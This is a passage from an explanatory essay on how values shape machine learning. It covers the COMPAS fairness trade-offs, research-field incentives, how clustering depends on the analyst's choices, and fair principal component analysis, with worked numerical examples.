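- Privacy. Some techniques limit how much a model can learn from any one person's data and add random noise. They reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for people who wrote tweets in African-American English.
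- Length of training. Networks learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping early does most damage to performance on those examples.

Hooker also doubts that developers can usually repair the data. To rebalance a dataset, they need to know in advance which attributes matter and have complete labels for those attributes and all their proxies. This is rarely possible with millions of unlabelled images.

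Unlike the case of the digit recogniser, the compression results provide evidence that a convenient choice favoured some people over others. When developers compress a network to make it cheaper to run, accuracy falls disproportionately for people who are rare in the data. A practical value, low cost, has then affected the outputs in a way that matters morally.

The disparity would have been smaller without the compression. A defender of the data view could answer that compression would not have hurt minorities more if they had been as common in the data as everyone else, and may be right. But when two causes work together, it makes little sense to blame only one. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues start from this idea in their mathematical work, where they aim for a precise theory of how design choices and properties of the data interact to amplify bias.

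### Calibration and equal error rates

People who agree about the data and the target can still disagree about whether the trained model is good. Biddle illustrates this with programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. Biddle argues that these programs are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because designing them requires trade-offs that reflect values and often seriously affect people's lives. Biddle also discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about one such program, COMPAS. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, with certain warnings, even though the program's maker kept its method secret.

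The best-known trade-off concerns fairness between racial groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of discriminating against Black defendants. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind the program, relied on different definitions of fairness:

- Equalised odds. Among people who will in fact reoffend, the program labels the same share of each group as high-risk, and it also does so among people who will not. ProPublica showed that COMPAS failed this test.
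- Calibration. Among people with a given score, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend. Northpointe replied that COMPAS passed this test.

Both demands sound reasonable, but a program generally cannot meet both when one group has a higher base rate, meaning that a larger share of its members reoffend. The following invented example has 100 people in each group and two possible scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
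|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| People with a high score | 50 | 25 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score (false alarms) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score (misses) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, since in both groups a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low score means a 20% chance. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

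A short derivation shows that this is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Let p be the base rate in a group, m the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and v the share of high scorers who reoffend. Out of N people, pN reoffend, and (1 − m)pN of these have high scores. They make up the share v of all high scorers, so the number of high scorers who do not reoffend is (1 − m)pN × (1 − v)/v. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false alarm rate:

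f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

For group A, this is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or about 0.33. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs and so does f, except in extreme cases such as a program that raises no false alarms. Loftus and colleagues credit the general result to Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and to Alexandra Chouldechova.

A court could require equal error rates. To match group A's rates, the program would have to give high scores to 75% of group B's 30 reoffenders and a third of its 70 non-reoffenders. Group B's high scorers would then include, on average, 22.5 people who reoffend and 23.3 who do not, so only about 49% of them would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. A judge who knew this would have reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant's group.

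The mathematics does not determine which property the court should give up. Equal false alarm rates matter to people who would not have reoffended and do not want their group to bear more of the mistaken detentions. Calibration matters to a judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, and to anyone who thinks people with equal risks should get equal treatment. Both positions are claims about what the state owes defendants, and more data would not decide between them. *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* draws the same conclusion about medical models, arguing that people have to decide which formal definition of fairness to put first because the definitions tend to exclude one another.

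Both tests also assume that the labels are accurate. If the police are more likely to accuse members of one group unfairly, the records will overstate how often that group reoffends, and a program can pass either test while reproducing the injustice. This concern applies to COMPAS, which Balagopalan and colleagues say was trained on rearrests as a biased stand-in for reoffending.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most of these statistical tests are not requirements of fairness. In his thought experiment, people are randomly assigned to two rooms, and each holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. The program ignores the rooms and uses the best possible information about each person, so it seems perfectly fair.

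Suppose that ten people in room A have coins with a 0.9 chance of heads and ten have coins with a 0.1 chance. In room B, ten people have coins with a 0.6 chance and ten have coins with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the program wrongly predicts heads for one of the ten people in room A who get tails, and for four of the ten in room B. The error rates differ only because room B's coins are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a fair program can violate all the usual statistical criteria except calibration within groups.

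The example is a strong reason not to equate unequal error rates with unfairness. It is less helpful for deciding what to do in a courtroom, where nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending. A gap in error rates there may mean that the records are less informative about one group, or that the police watch that group more closely. This is consistent with Hedden's view, since a gap can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in itself. The choice between measures is also still a moral one, because Hedden defends one answer by appealing to a judgement about which treatment of people is fair, and a designer who relies on that answer relies on the judgement too.

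### What the research field rewards

Developers usually take their measure of success from a research field that rewards some achievements more than others. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) investigated which achievements the field rewards, using the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, annotated over 3,500 sentences, and noted every quality that a sentence presented as desirable.

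Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Most (68%) did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 98% did not mention possible harms. Company influence grew over the decade, with the share of papers that had an author from a company rising from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. When funding is also counted, 79% of the later papers had ties to companies.

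Pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement about the values in each paper was only moderate after correcting for chance. Birhane and colleagues also define a value very broadly, as any property considered desirable in a thing of its kind, such as speed in an antelope. Most of the values at the top of their list could be epistemic, so the counts alone do not show that moral or political values shaped the research. The researchers instead base that claim on their reading of the texts, arguing that the field defines values such as performance and efficiency in ways that tend to concentrate power. The evidence about companies is also mixed. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, examined almost 11,000 conference papers and found that those from industry did not lag behind academic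 ones in considering social impact. They also found that companies published on fashionable topics two years earlier on average, which suggests that companies help set the agenda.

The near-total silence about harms describes an earlier period. In 2020 NeurIPS asked researchers to add statements about the broader impact of their work, which *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses, and in 2021 it introduced a checklist for papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Seven of the ten became more common in AI research. Abstracts in computer vision still stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, while fields such as human-computer interaction put more weight on openness. Birhane and colleagues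 had warned that automatic methods find the values that are easy to spot and miss those expressed more subtly, so the larger study may have missed some.

Rewards of this kind can also affect which learning algorithms the field develops. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) examine the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. A deep network's success in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which tested programs on classifying images, is usually said to have convinced researchers that the method was better. Dotan and Milli argue that the contest also changed what "better" meant. Deep networks generally need a lot of data and computing power, while older methods often do better with little, so the people who choose the size of a test's data set can also determine which method wins.

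According to Dotan and Milli, deep learning's success after 2012 reinforced itself. Researchers committed to it gathered more data, and companies built chips and software for it, so it did even better in the next comparison. The computing power behind leading results had doubled about every two years before 2012, but then began doubling every 3.4 months. Dotan and Milli conclude that the new standards work against privacy and the environment, and favour the centralisation of power because few organisations can afford to compete.

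Even given this history, the shift may still have had a good epistemic justification. Where data and computing power are plentiful, a test with plenty of both is the right way to find out which method predicts best. But a hospital with 300 records of a rare disease needs a different test, and a field that rewards only success in large contests will do less to help it. In this way, values affect which methods a designer can choose from, even if the designer chooses purely for accuracy.

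Contests like ImageNet are benchmarks. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a benchmark for prediction combines a learning problem, a standard data set, a formula for the score and a public ranking. The American defence research agency DARPA adopted this approach in the late 1980s, after years in which researchers had delivered far less than they promised and the agency could not tell whether they were making progress. The approach has since spread to many sciences, and the pursuit of high scores can produce knowledge. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for models that had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark for predicting the structure of proteins.

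Freiesleben and Zezulka compare a benchmark to an intelligence test, since a score on either means little without an argument about what it measures. A benchmark score supports a conclusion about new cases from the same population if there are enough independent test cases that were not used to build the model. Broader conclusions need further assumptions. For example, someone who infers from ImageNet scores that computers are getting better at classifying images in general must assume that success carries over to other collections of images and that the benchmark's categories capture what people mean by the task.

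Even when all these assumptions hold, the prediction may not be one that anyone should want. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs for scoring patients' health risks, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. A program could come first in such a comparison, with a valid score, and still rank healthier white patients above sicker Black patients.

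## Grouping data without labels

An insurer can check a patient's predicted costs against the following year's bills, but nobody can check a clustering this way, because the records contain no correct groups to compare it with. Ben-David (2018) argues in *Clustering* that this makes the problem ill defined, and warns that different algorithms may group the same data in dramatically different ways. The groups therefore depend heavily on what the analyst chooses before running the program.

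### The choices behind a clustering

As in the studies of compartment syndrome and fatty liver disease, the analyst has to choose the features, their scaling, a distance measure, and either the number of groups or a rule for finding it. A common measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. The analyst also needs an objective, a standard for judging which of two groupings is better.

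One very popular method, k-means, looks for the grouping with the lowest sum of squared distances between the patients and the centres of their groups. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the number of groups, k, and k starting positions for the centres.
2. Assign each patient to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its patients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no patient changes group.

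Steps 2 and 3 never raise the sum, so the procedure always stops, but not always at the best grouping. Analysts usually run it from many starting positions and keep the result with the lowest sum. Cheng and colleagues grouped their patients with compartment syndrome using a closely related method that takes actual patients as the centres.

Hierarchical clustering builds groups by merging:

1. Put each patient in a group of their own.
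2. Merge the two groups that are closest together.
3. Repeat until only one group is left. The record of the merges is a tree, with small groups inside larger ones.
4. Cut the tree at some level to get separate groups.

This method needs a definition of the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their most distant members.

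### Four patients in different units

Suppose a hospital knows only the age and yearly income of its four patients. Two are 30 and two are 60. In each pair, one earns 20,000 and the other 60,000. An analyst runs k-means with k = 2.

If the analyst records income in thousands, the incomes are 20 and 60. A split by income puts patients of different ages together, so each patient is 15 years from the centre of their group, and the sum of squares is 4 × 15² = 900. A split by age puts patients with different incomes together, so each is 20 units from the centre, and the sum is 4 × 20² = 1,600, which makes the split by income better.

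If the analyst records income in tens of thousands, the incomes become 2 and 6. The sum for the split by income is still 900, but the sum for the split by age falls to 4 × 2² = 16.

The analyst could also standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. Every age and every income then becomes either −1 or 1, and the two splits tie.

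| Income recorded in | Sum for the split by income | Sum for the split by age | Best grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 900 | 1,600 | By income |
| Tens of thousands | 900 | 16 | By age |
| Standardised units (age too) | 4 | 4 | Tie |

No other way of dividing the four patients into two groups does as well as the best grouping in each row. The starting positions determine the result when there is a tie, and they can matter even without one. If income is measured in thousands and the two patients who earn 20,000 are the starting centres, each of the other two joins the patient of the same age. Nobody changes group after that, so the program stops at the split by age, even though the split by income has a much lower sum.

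The facts about the patients are the same in all three rows, but changing the unit of income changes how much a difference in income counts compared with a difference in age. Standardising makes the original units irrelevant, but it assumes that a typical difference in age matters as much as a typical difference in income. It also makes the comparison of any two patients depend on who else is in the data. If the hospital admitted a millionaire, the standard deviation of income would rise, and the gap between 20,000 and 60,000 would shrink relative to the gap in age.

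### One list of ages, three groupings

The choice of objective can change the groups even when scaling is not an issue. Suppose the hospital has six patients, aged 20, 30, 41, 53, 66 and 80, and the analyst asks for two groups based only on age.

| Method | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Single linkage | 20, 30, 41, 53, 66 | 80 |
| Complete linkage | 20, 30, 41, 53 | 66, 80 |
| k-means (best grouping) | 20, 30, 41 | 53, 66, 80 |

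Single linkage merges across the smallest gaps first, so it leaves out the patient beyond the largest gap. Complete linkage avoids groups whose most distant members are far apart. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances between patients and the centre of their group. Every patient in a wide group adds to that sum, so k-means tends to favour groups of similar size.

Ben-David traces such disagreements to a conflict in the ordinary idea of a cluster. People want similar things grouped together and dissimilar things kept apart. But when things are spread out along a line, each is similar to its neighbours while the two ends are very different, so any grouping must either put the two ends together or separate some neighbours. More data of the same kind would not remove this conflict.

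### The ugly duckling theorem

Counting everything that is true of the patients does not let an analyst group them without favouring some features, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. His ugly duckling theorem, named after Hans Christian Andersen's story, implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans if every shared predicate counts equally.

A predicate is anything that can be true or false of an object, such as "is white". For this purpose, two predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one. Suppose there are only three objects, swan A, swan B and a duckling. A predicate can be true or false of each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates. They are true of:

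- nothing
- swan A only
- swan B only
- the duckling only
- both swans
- swan A and the duckling
- swan B and the duckling
- all three.

Any two of the three objects (swan A, swan B and the duckling) share exactly two predicates, the one that is true of only those two and the one that is true of all three.

Given n objects, a predicate that two of them share must be true of both, but it can be true or false of each of the other n − 2. Any two objects therefore share 2ⁿ⁻² predicates.

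Any two of the hospital's four patients share 4 of the 16 predicates. The two 30-year-olds share "is 30" and three others. The 30-year-old who earns 20,000 and the 60-year-old who earns 60,000 differ in both age and income, but they share "is either 30 and earns 20,000 or 60 and earns 60,000" and three others. The second pair seems less alike only because we give such an odd predicate less weight than "is 30".

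The weights therefore cannot come from counting predicates, much as no learning algorithm is best when all possible situations count equally, a result known from the no-free-lunch theorems. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the ugly duckling theorem as one case of a general theorem that also covers a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one does. All the emeralds examined before that date are both green and grue, so the observations alone cannot explain why we expect the next one to be green.

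In *The Foundations of Cognitive Relativity* (1991), Watanabe traced weights to values, concluding that concepts for knowing the world have to merge with a kind of evaluation guided by "occasion-dependent values." The paper denies that this makes science arbitrary, and holds that science's historical development is practically unique. An occasion-dependent value need not be moral or political, and could be no more than what a person is trying to find out at the time.

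Many philosophers reply that most predicates do not correspond to real properties. On this view, "is a swan" should count because it picks out a real similarity, unlike "is either swan A or the duckling". Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, finds it surprisingly hard to turn this idea into a rule. One option is to count only fundamental physical properties, such as the mass and charge of particles, but ordinary objects do not usually resemble each other in those respects.

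The philosopher David Armstrong allowed more properties. If an object is both red and square, he counted "red and square" as a property too, but he rejected properties joined by "or". Blumson, following John Bacon, shows that these rules are self-defeating because they leave each object with only one property, and two different objects with nothing in common. "Red" is true of exactly the same things as "red, or both red and square", which is an "or" property and so should not exist. "Red" can exist only if it is the same property as "red and square", and by the same reasoning "square" is that property too.

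Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates but give them different weights. Philosophers disagree about what the weights represent. For Goodman they reflect how important a property is to somebody, while for David Lewis they reflect how natural it is, which doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Blumson leaves the question open. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting each predicate by the length of the computer program that generates the set of objects it is true of. Predicates with shorter programs get more weight. This requires no moral judgement, although somebody has to choose the programming language.

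The theorem therefore supports only part of the claim that values are embedded in clustering. It establishes that some predicates must count more than others, but analysts could prefer those predicates because they are natural, simple, useful or fair. In practice, analysts assign weights when they choose features and units. A feature they leave out has a weight of zero, and recording income in tens of thousands instead of thousands divides its contribution to the squared distance by 100.

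### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Once the analyst has fixed the distances, one might still hope for a single correct way to turn them into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can satisfy three conditions that all sound reasonable:

- Scale invariance. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- Richness. Every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
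- Consistency. If distances within groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the groups do not change.

To see why the conditions conflict, suppose that a method satisfies all three. By richness, there is a set of distances, D, for which it puts all the patients in one group, and another set, E, for which it puts each patient in a separate group. Now shrink all the distances in E by the same factor until each is smaller than the corresponding distance in D. By scale invariance, the method still puts each patient in a separate group. But one could also get these small distances by starting from D and moving the patients closer together. Since the method puts them all in one group for D, consistency requires it to keep them in one group, which contradicts the result from scale invariance.

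Ruling out these two extreme groupings does not help when there are four or more patients, because the same conflict arises between other groupings and finer versions of them.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Single linkage can satisfy each pair with a different rule for when to stop merging.

| Stop merging when | Satisfies | Violates | Example of the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| k groups remain | Scale invariance, consistency | Richness | If k is 2, the result is never three groups, however distinct they are. |
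| the closest groups are more than r apart | Richness, consistency | Scale invariance | If r is 15, patients aged 30 and 40 are together. With ages in months they are 120 apart, so they are separate. |
| the closest groups are further apart than a fixed share of the largest distance between any two patients | Scale invariance, richness | Consistency | If the share is a quarter, patients aged 30, 40 and 60 are all separate, because the limit is 7.5 years. If the oldest is 90 instead, the limit is 15 years and the two youngest join. |

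The last example also gives a reason to doubt the consistency condition. No two patients have become closer in age, but those aged 30 and 40 do seem to belong together more when the third is 90 than when the third is 60. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, illustrate this objection with a picture of six clear groups. After a change that the condition covers, the six groups are no worse than before, but a division into three is now even better. They conclude that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg stated the conditions, not from clustering itself.

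Ackerman and Ben-David restate the conditions for scores that measure how good a grouping is. Consistency then requires only that shrinking distances within groups and increasing distances between them does not worsen the original grouping's score, though another grouping may now score better. They prove that several natural scores satisfy all three restated conditions, including two for which lower is better. The "weakest link" is the longest step needed to move between patients within a group, divided by the shortest distance between groups. The "relative margin" takes one patient from each group as a representative, divides every other patient's distance to the nearest representative by their distance to the second nearest, and averages the results, using the representatives that give the lowest average.

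This answers the theorem but does not settle which grouping an analyst should choose, because scores that satisfy the same conditions can rank groupings differently. For the six ages, the weakest link is 0.93 for single linkage, 1.08 for complete linkage and 1.17 for k-means, so single linkage ranks first. The relative margin is 0.39 for single linkage and 0.38 for the other two, so single linkage narrowly ranks last.

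In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn think the restated condition is too weak, because it allows the best grouping to change even when the natural number of groups has not. They require the groups to stay the same unless that number changes. To find it, they use a version of the "elbow method", which picks the number of groups that improves by the largest factor on the best result with one group fewer. For the six ages, the lowest k-means sum is about 2,529 with one group, 585 with two and 220 with three. The second group cuts the sum by a factor of 4.3 and the third by 2.7. Further groups bring smaller improvements than the second, so the method picks two.

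With this change, single linkage satisfies all three conditions. Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove the same for k-means only when the groups are similar in size and well separated. Their proof assumes that each point is more than five times as far from any other centre as from its own, and that no group is more than one and a half times as large as another. They link this to a view among theorists that "clustering is difficult only when it does not matter", meaning that the difficulty comes from data without clear groups. This is somewhat reassuring for an astronomer whose stars fall into distinct clumps, but a hospital may want to divide patients into groups even though patients often don't form clear ones.

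### From purposes to values

These results show that analysts have to make choices that the data do not settle. von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering: Science or Art?*, argue that these choices depend on what someone wants the groups for, so nobody can judge a clustering algorithm apart from its use. Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, similarly hold that no data set has a unique best clustering and that people cannot fully automate the task.

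Ben-David complains that many users ignore this. When asked why they chose an algorithm, even sophisticated scientists say that it is common in their field, runs fast or came with their software. Ben-David compares them to a doctor who prescribes a drug because it is the cheapest or because colleagues like it. Speed and convenience are practical benefits, so on the usual definition non-epistemic values motivate many of these choices. But these values rarely justify the choices, and the users could have had better reasons.

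Even when the right grouping depends on a purpose, it depends on moral or social values only in some cases.

One of Ben-David's examples is grouping plants to predict how far a fungus could spread. Suppose a botanist knows that the fungus can cross gaps of up to 10 metres. The botanist should use single linkage and stop merging when the closest groups are more than 10 metres apart. Complete linkage would be a mistake because it could cut a long hedge into pieces, even though the fungus can travel from one end to the other. The stopping rule violates scale invariance, as it should, because 10 metres and 10 kilometres are very different distances for a fungus. The purpose determines the method, but every reason for the choice is a fact about the fungus. The botanist can test the result by watching whether the fungus moves from one group to another.

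The botanist may have a practical reason for studying this fungus, such as concern for farmers. That makes the clustering value-laden only in the weak sense that a value helped bring it about. But if a farmer plans to burn every plant in an infected group, the harm of errors becomes relevant. The 10-metre figure is uncertain, and choosing a limit of 8 or 15 metres means weighing healthy plants burned against infected plants missed.

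Dividing neighbourhoods into school districts, another of Ben-David's examples, is different. A hypothetical town has four neighbourhoods with equal numbers of children, at the corners of a rectangle 4 kilometres from north to south and 3 from east to west. The two northern neighbourhoods are rich and the two southern ones are poor. The analyst runs k-means on the locations, with k = 2, and the town will build a school at the centre of each district.

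A northern and a southern district would put every neighbourhood 1.5 kilometres from its school, with a sum of squares of 4 × 1.5² = 9. An eastern and a western district would put every neighbourhood 2 kilometres away, with a sum of 4 × 2² = 16. The program picks the plan with the smaller sum, which separates rich children from poor children, although the data do not include income. The town could have mixed schools if each child travelled half a kilometre further. Ben-David's requirement that districts be reasonably balanced in size does not decide between the plans, because both meet it. No true set of districts exists for the analyst to discover, so someone has to make a social and political judgement about whether mixed schools are worth the longer journeys.

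"Short journeys" can mean several things, and different clustering objectives correspond to different meanings. A town council that asks only for short journeys therefore leaves a judgement to whoever chooses the objective, although a defender of neutrality could say that the council has made the judgement and the rest is a technical problem. As Cohen-Addad and colleagues define them, k-means minimises the sum of squared distances, k-median the sum of distances and k-centre the largest distance. Suppose ten families live at one end of a 10-kilometre road, one family lives at the other end, and the town can put a school anywhere along it. The k-median objective puts the school next to the ten families, k-means puts it 0.9 kilometres away from them, and k-centre puts it halfway along the road.

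Choosing among these objectives means deciding how much one family's long journey matters compared with ten families' short ones. The council could make this decision if someone explained the options. Otherwise, the analyst makes it by choosing an objective, perhaps the software's default.

Facts can settle how best to serve the botanist's purpose, which is to predict something, but they do not determine who should bear the longer journeys when the council divides benefits and burdens among people. Dependence on purpose therefore leads to dependence on moral or social values only if serving the purpose requires weighing some interests against others. Much of the clustering that guides decisions about people meets this condition, but not all clustering does. The argument from purpose therefore does not establish even the moderate version of the claim about values for every use of the method.

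Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, distinguishes realist from constructive aims. Researchers with a realist aim want to discover a real division, such as that between species. Those with a constructive aim want to divide the data for practical reasons, whether or not the groups differ in any deep way. This distinction does not determine whether a task raises moral questions. Organising a database so that searches run faster is a constructive aim, and it need not raise any. A realist aim can raise them, as in Ben-David's third example, finding records from different hospitals that belong to the same patient. There is a fact about which records belong together, but the program can make two kinds of error. If it joins the records of two people, a doctor may rely on the wrong list of allergies, and if it leaves one person's records apart, the doctor may miss an illness. Ben-David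 gives priority to avoiding the first error. The natural justification is that this error would do more harm, which is an argument from inductive risk.

Even researchers with a realist aim cannot tell from the data alone which groups are real. Hennig points out that the division between men and women is real, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ significantly. Researchers have to say what kind of group they are looking for and how it should show up in the data. For example, a biologist looking for species should avoid k-means and complete linkage, because some species are spread over much larger areas than others and both methods penalise large distances within a group too heavily. This reason depends on the biologist's purpose, but it is about how species are spread and involves no moral judgement.

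Cases are hardest to classify when the analyst has no definite purpose yet. Suppose the hospital groups its four patients by age and income, with income in thousands, just to see what patterns there are, and gets a richer group and a poorer one. A year later, a manager assigns three nurses to one group and two to the other. The patients' care now depends on their income, and would have depended on their age if the analyst had recorded income in tens of thousands. Nobody considered whether age or income was the better reason for giving someone more care. Van Mechelen and colleagues say that users' concerns should ideally come before the choice of method, and Hennig asks researchers to state openly what they require of their clusters. If the analyst had stated these requirements, the manager could have seen that the groups were not designed for assigning nurses.

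## Compressing data without labels

A hospital with 115 measurements for each patient may want to reduce them to a few numbers rather than sort the patients into groups. Doctors could then plot everyone on a screen, or a later program would have less to process. A short description leaves something out, so somebody has to decide which information the hospital can do without.

### Principal component analysis

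The standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which works as follows:

1. Subtract the average from each measurement, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Find the direction along which the patients vary most. A direction is a weighted sum of the measurements, such as 0.8 × blood pressure + 0.6 × heart rate.
3. Find the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and continue until there are d directions.
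4. Replace each patient's record with their positions along these d directions.

An analyst can rebuild an approximate version of each patient's record from the d numbers. The squared distance between the real and rebuilt records is the patient's reconstruction error, and no other choice of d directions gives a lower total over all the patients. As in clustering, the result depends on the units, so analysts often standardise the measurements first.

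Suppose a hospital takes two measurements from 100 patients and wants to keep one number for each. In 90 patients only the first measurement varies, with a variance (average squared distance from the centre) of 1. In the other 10 only the second varies, with a variance of 4. Both groups average zero on both measurements. Dropping the first measurement gives a total error of 90 × 1 = 90, and dropping the second gives 10 × 4 = 40, so PCA keeps the first. All ten patients in the small group then have the value zero and can't be told apart in the compressed data.

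The analyst could instead weight the two groups equally. The average error is then (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without the first measurement and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 without the second. To minimize this error, the hospital should keep the second measurement and drop the first, which makes the 90 patients indistinguishable.

Counting each patient equally can favour the smaller group. With 22 patients in the small group, dropping their measurement would add 88 to the total squared error, and PCA would still drop it. With 23, dropping it would add 92, so PCA would keep it and lose all the variation among the other 90 patients.

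### Unequal errors in faces and credit records

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, looked for this problem in real data. When they compressed photographs of faces from 1,764 pixels to 20 numbers or fewer, the average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, by up to about 10% of the total error. The gap remained when they sampled men and women with equal probability, so a shortage of women's photographs cannot be the whole explanation. In a set of credit records, the error was higher for less educated customers.

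A group's error may be higher only because its members vary in more ways, so Samadi and colleagues defined a group's loss as its error under the shared directions minus its error under the best d directions for that group alone. Women's loss was also much higher than men's. The researchers' remedy, fair PCA, minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses, and they prove that these losses are equal at the optimum. In the photographs, fair PCA reduced women's loss and increased men's.

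The "price" in the paper's title is the one extra number per person that the algorithm may need to do as well as the best fair solution with d numbers. *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues, 2019) proves that the extra number is not needed when there are two groups. It also proposes a different rule, which maximises the smallest variance that any group keeps.

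The two rules can favour opposite groups. In the hospital example, a slanted direction that keeps a share s of the large group's variance keeps a share 1 − s of the small group's. The large group loses 1 − s and the small group loses 4s, and these losses are equal when s = 0.2. The amounts they keep, s and 4(1 − s), are equal when s = 0.8.

| Rule | Variance kept in the large group (of 1) | Variance kept in the small group (of 4) | Total error |
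|---|---|---|---|
| Count patients equally | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Count groups equally | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| Minimise the largest loss (Samadi and colleagues) | 0.2 | 3.2 | 80 |
| Maximise the smallest amount kept (Tantipongpipat and colleagues) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50 |

One rule meant to be fair keeps 20% of the large group's variance and 80% of the small group's, and the other does the reverse. More data would not help choose between them, because the rules rest on different views of what the hospital owes each group.

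The groups compete only because they have to share one direction, and in this example neither would lose anything if each had its own. Samadi and colleagues do not use separate directions because using different models for different populations "raises legal and ethical concerns". The trade-off that fair PCA is supposed to manage therefore exists partly for moral reasons.

Later work has made fair compression faster and extended it to another method. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) presents an algorithm that adds directions one at a time, keeps the added loss equal for two groups at each step, and runs in under three seconds on every data set tested. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) applies a similar fairness goal to a method that describes each record as a sum of parts.

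In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) study compromises between low total error and a low loss for the worst-served group. They prove that, under a technical condition, each compromise is the same as ordinary PCA with different weights on the groups, so ordinary PCA is one choice of weights among many. They also prove that the first small improvement for the worst-served group usually increases total error very little.

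They tested this on 6,055 people in an American health survey who had worn activity monitors on their wrists, compressing 288 readings per person to two numbers. Ordinary PCA had the highest loss for children and teenagers, even though the analysis already gave four age groups equal weight. A moderate fairness penalty cut the worst group's loss by a median of 18.5% on people held out of training, and raised the overall error by only 0.05%. The median loss for children and teenagers fell from 291 to 237, but loss rose in the other three groups, including from a median of 85 to 108 among people aged 40 to 64.

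Most people who run PCA probably never consider how to weight groups, because the usual method counts every row equally. This is reasonable for an engineer compressing vibration readings from a bridge, or for a statistician summarising a whole population. But if a hospital will use the compressed records to decide on care, it needs a reason to think the discarded variation doesn't matter for those decisions. Preserving one group's medical differences by discarding another's is a moral choice, even if the analyst doesn't notice making it.

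### Separating hidden factors

A PCA direction may mix several factors, such as age and blood pressure. Many researchers would prefer each number in the compressed description to stand for one factor. For pictures of toy cars, one number might record the type of car and another the camera angle. Researchers call such a description disentangled, and some hoped that neural networks could find one without labels.

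Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that separating the hidden factors behind unlabeled data is impossible without inductive biases. Suppose that all of a patient's readings depend on two hidden factors, heart function and lung function, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and follow that same bell curve. A model that uses these new quantities fits the readings exactly as well, but a change in heart function alone alters both of its numbers. The readings alone are not enough to determine which pair is real. The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, and each set of factors has infinitely many alternatives that mix them in this way.

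This is another case of underdetermination, and the missing assumptions could again come from facts, such as how hearts and lungs work. Locatello and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that methods with suitable assumptions can use.

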